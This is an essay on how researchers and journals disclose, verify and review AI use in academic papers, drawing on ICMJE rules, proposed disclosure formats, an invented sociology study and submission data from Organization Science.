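In January, ICMJE added a separate section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). It says authors should describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, and help with data, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks authors to name the tool and its purpose, and ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. These rules do not specify how much detail to give.

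The shortest disclosure format is a general statement of a few lines. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) disclose that Claude Code helped write their data-processing and statistical code, that they reviewed all of it, and that Claude helped outline the discussion and smooth awkward phrasing. Readers learn from such a statement which tools the authors used, but not which decisions the tools influenced.

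A general statement can be much longer. Heidari and Mohseni describe AI's part in each round of revision and link to a log of every literature search. Claude drafted their statement from the record of its sessions, and they checked the draft. Such a record is probably more complete than anyone's memory, but using it this way means that the account of the AI's role comes partly from the AI itself.

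A second format is a log. Paci, in *With Great Powers*, a guide to agents for social scientists, wants the data and code that authors publish to include three more things:

- **Inputs:** the prompts, plans and background files the researcher gave the agent.
- **Throughputs:** the agent's reasoning, its intermediate results and the points at which the researcher approved them.
- **Outputs:** the finished files, with the model and version that produced them.

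A register also marks each file as the work of a human, an agent or both, and records whether a person has verified it. Agents keep the log as they work, so it takes little effort to produce. Paci cites 2026 policies of the American Economic Association and the *American Political Science Review* in support of this kind of record. But reviewers would have to read the logs, and even with a perfect log, nobody can repeat a session once the company has retired the model.

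Bianchini and Coroama propose a third format, a scale of involvement for each task. It builds on the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a list of 14 roles that many journals already use to show which author did what. Next to the authors' names, each role gets a score for AI:

| Score | AI's involvement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional suggestions or minor help |
| 2 | Support with specific parts of the task |
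| 3 | A substantial contribution, with extensive human involvement |
| 4 | Much of the task, with active human involvement |
| 5 | The task done largely autonomously, with limited human intervention |

For their own paper, they gave AI a 2 for conceptualization, a 3 for both formal analysis and the original draft, and a 0 for supervision. If many journals collected such scores, researchers could study whether AI replaces human co-authors in particular tasks. A related scheme, GAIDeT, focuses on which tasks people delegate and how much oversight those tasks need.

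The scale's weakness is that it measures how much work AI did, which can differ greatly from how much it decided. An agent might earn a 1 for suggesting a single line of code that determines the result, such as a rule for weighting a survey, and a 5 for writing 2,000 lines to carry out a detailed plan without making any important decision.

### A disclosure for an invented study

Suppose two sociologists, Hart and Okoye, study an insurance company that closed some of its offices at short notice. They want to know whether the staff who had to work from home joined more local groups within a year than staff whose offices stayed open. They publish their code and data, and this disclosure covers six of the 14 roles:

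| Role | Author | AI score | What the authors declare | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Hart | 1 | Hart chose the question; Claude listed earlier studies | Only when Hart filed the question |
| Methodology | Both | 3 | Claude found the closures; the authors designed the comparison with its help | Whether the closures happened and the comparison is fair |
| Data curation | Okoye | 4 | Claude Code wrote the cleaning script; Okoye read every line | What the script does, but not whether Okoye read it |
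| Formal analysis | Okoye | 5 | Claude Code carried out a plan filed in advance | Whether the code follows the plan and reproduces the results |
| Original draft | Hart | 0 | Hart wrote it without AI | Almost nothing |
| Review and editing | Both | 2 | Claude shortened paragraphs and corrected grammar | Almost nothing, unless the authors publish both versions |

A reader can check most of what the authors declare about the product, such as the code and the closures, but hardly anything they declare about themselves. She therefore has to trust them on the rows that matter most for human judgement, which record who chose the question and who read the code.

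A log would help with some of this. Suppose it records that the agent recommended leaving online groups out of the count and that Okoye replied, "Sounds good." The scale doesn't capture this exchange, because the score for data curation would still be 4 if Okoye had thought of the rule herself. A reader of the log can see where the rule came from and rerun the analysis with online groups included, but still can't tell whether Okoye thought about it for an hour before replying, or whether Hart discussed it with another chatbot on her phone.

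### Why process is hard to verify

Software that detects AI writing is of limited help. Gartenberg and colleagues used a detector called Pangram, which wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts in an independent test. But it can't detect AI use in coding or background research. Their own article scored 8.8 per cent and counted as fully human, although AI had helped with its code, outline and phrasing. They use the scores only to study trends across thousands of texts. They advise against rejecting papers automatically, because scores for individual papers are imperfect and authors would learn to game them.

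Honest authors can also get their disclosures wrong. In Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative, few analysts mentioned the agent that had swayed their decisions, though they don't appear to have been hiding it. Other authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because it may count against a paper and nobody is likely to discover the omission. Heidari and Mohseni expect honest reporting only if legitimate use carries no stigma, and they warn that blanket bans would lead researchers to hide their use of AI.

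They would rather test whether authors can answer for the work, because reviewers' questions can expose authors who only claim to understand a result. For the same reason, they want papers to separate core references, which the authors have read and understood, from those the authors have only skimmed. A core reference is mislabelled if an author can't discuss it.

### Asking authors to defend the paper

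STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying one version of such a test. For its 2027 edition, it requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. A video is easy to collect and ties a particular person to the claims. But the author chooses what to cover and can read out an AI-written script, and the other authors may understand the work much less well than the one who presents it.

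Live questions are harder to prepare for. An editor could ask Okoye why the study leaves out online groups and what she would expect if it included them. To answer for the rule, she needs to say more than that the data came that way. She could reply that the theory concerns people meeting near home, and that online groups would probably shrink the difference because everyone can join them.

A journal couldn't question everyone who submits a paper, but it could question those whose papers it is seriously considering. Between ChatGPT's release and February 2026, *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, invited revisions of 485 papers, or about 12 a month. A 20-minute call about each would take roughly four hours a month, plus preparation. The editor would have to make the calls, because many social science journals hide authors' names from reviewers. She would also have to judge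 the substance of the answers rather than their fluency, because some authors would be nervous or working in a second language.

Such a call tests whether authors understand a decision, not whether they made it. The analysts in the farming trial, for example, could defend choices that the agent had steered them towards. The test is good enough for accountability, because readers need someone who can explain the work, correct it and, if necessary, withdraw it. It isn't enough for deciding who deserves credit for an idea, or whether a whole field is following one model's tendencies. Logs, though incomplete, are more useful for both.

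### Forty-two per cent more submissions

Disclosures and interviews do not reduce the number of papers that someone has to read. Gartenberg and colleagues, all editors at *Organization Science*, found that the journal received 42 per cent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through the earlier period, which they call "before ChatGPT". If submissions were already rising in 2023, the comparison understates the increase.

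They attribute nearly all of the growth to AI because submissions with little or no detectable AI writing fell while all other categories grew. But the figures would look much the same if the journal had become more popular for some other reason and many of its usual authors had also started to write with AI.

The papers with the most AI writing did worst. The table covers first submissions since ChatGPT's release, grouped by the detector's score for the abstract:

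| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 12% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3% |

Editors handled about eight submissions for every invitation in the group with the lowest AI-use scores and 32 in the group with the highest. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer predicted the editors' decisions, so the score may mostly reflect who relies on AI, rather than AI writing ruining good papers. The editors have the same amount of work either way. The journal raised its deputy editors from six to eleven and doubled its active senior editors to about 60. They are volunteers, and some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

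### AI in the reviews

Reviewers are using AI too, and more than 30 per cent of recent reviews at the journal show some sign of it. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data, and were much harder to read. The researchers measured this focus crudely, by counting words such as "mechanism" and "sample". Still, a shift away from data is worrying when agents are producing code that runs but returns wrong numbers.

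This seems to contradict King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts. The difference may come from how people used the systems. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a report to save time is unlikely to get the best report it can produce, and many of the journal's reviews came from older models. So far, AI-written reviews have not measurably changed the journal's decisions, perhaps because editors ignore them.

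ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission, and to disclose any use. They must also keep the manuscript confidential, which may rule out uploading it to an outside company's system. A journal can avoid that problem by running a model on its own computers. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Loupos and colleagues think journals can't keep AI out of peer review and should build it into the process.

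Heidari and Mohseni would let AI openly check statistics, code, references and compliance with a journal's formal requirements, and replicate results independently. For Hart and Okoye's paper, a system could confirm that the references exist, rerun the code and compare the analysis with the filed plan. A human reviewer would judge whether staff could have seen the closures coming, whether leaving out online groups makes sense and whether the finding matters. The editor would know the reviewer's name, and the reviewer would answer for the recommendation.

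If AI reviews are better, requiring a human recommendation could lead to worse decisions, but Heidari and Mohseni's case for it doesn't depend on people being more accurate. One purpose of review is to find out whether another person can understand and challenge the claim, so a reviewer who can't follow the argument has learned something the authors need to know. The recommendation is also a judgement about what a field should value. An editor can ask a named reviewer to explain that judgement, which would quickly expose someone who had pasted in a chatbot's report.

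The reviewer should write down her own view of the central argument before opening the AI system's report, for the same reason an analyst should choose her weights before consulting an agent. The journal can still send authors every fault the system finds.

### Reducing the flood

Human review can survive only if the number of papers stays within what people can read. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this will require limits on how many papers each author may submit. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest considering a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once. Most authors would pay little, but the fee would need exceptions for researchers with little money, and it could penalise the few who produce a lot of good work. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief argues that journals should design a new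 system from scratch rather than adjust the present one.

Part of the pressure comes from universities. A ranking by the University of Texas at Dallas counts business schools' papers in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues picked 48 schools whose output in those journals had grown strongly after the ranking began in 2005, and matched each with a school that had a similar earlier record but whose output had grown less. After ChatGPT appeared, annual submissions per school rose by about 1.2 more papers in the first group than in the second, and all of the extra papers showed signs of AI writing. The gap shrank and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level when they left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

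The evidence is therefore suggestive, but the incentive is clear. If a university pays its staff a bonus for each paper in a listed journal, and an agent makes papers easier to write, staff have good reason to submit more. Gartenberg and colleagues want universities to disclose such bonuses and promotion committees to read papers instead of counting them. Heidari and Mohseni propose that committees judge a few works that the researcher selects, which would also give them time to ask her about each one.
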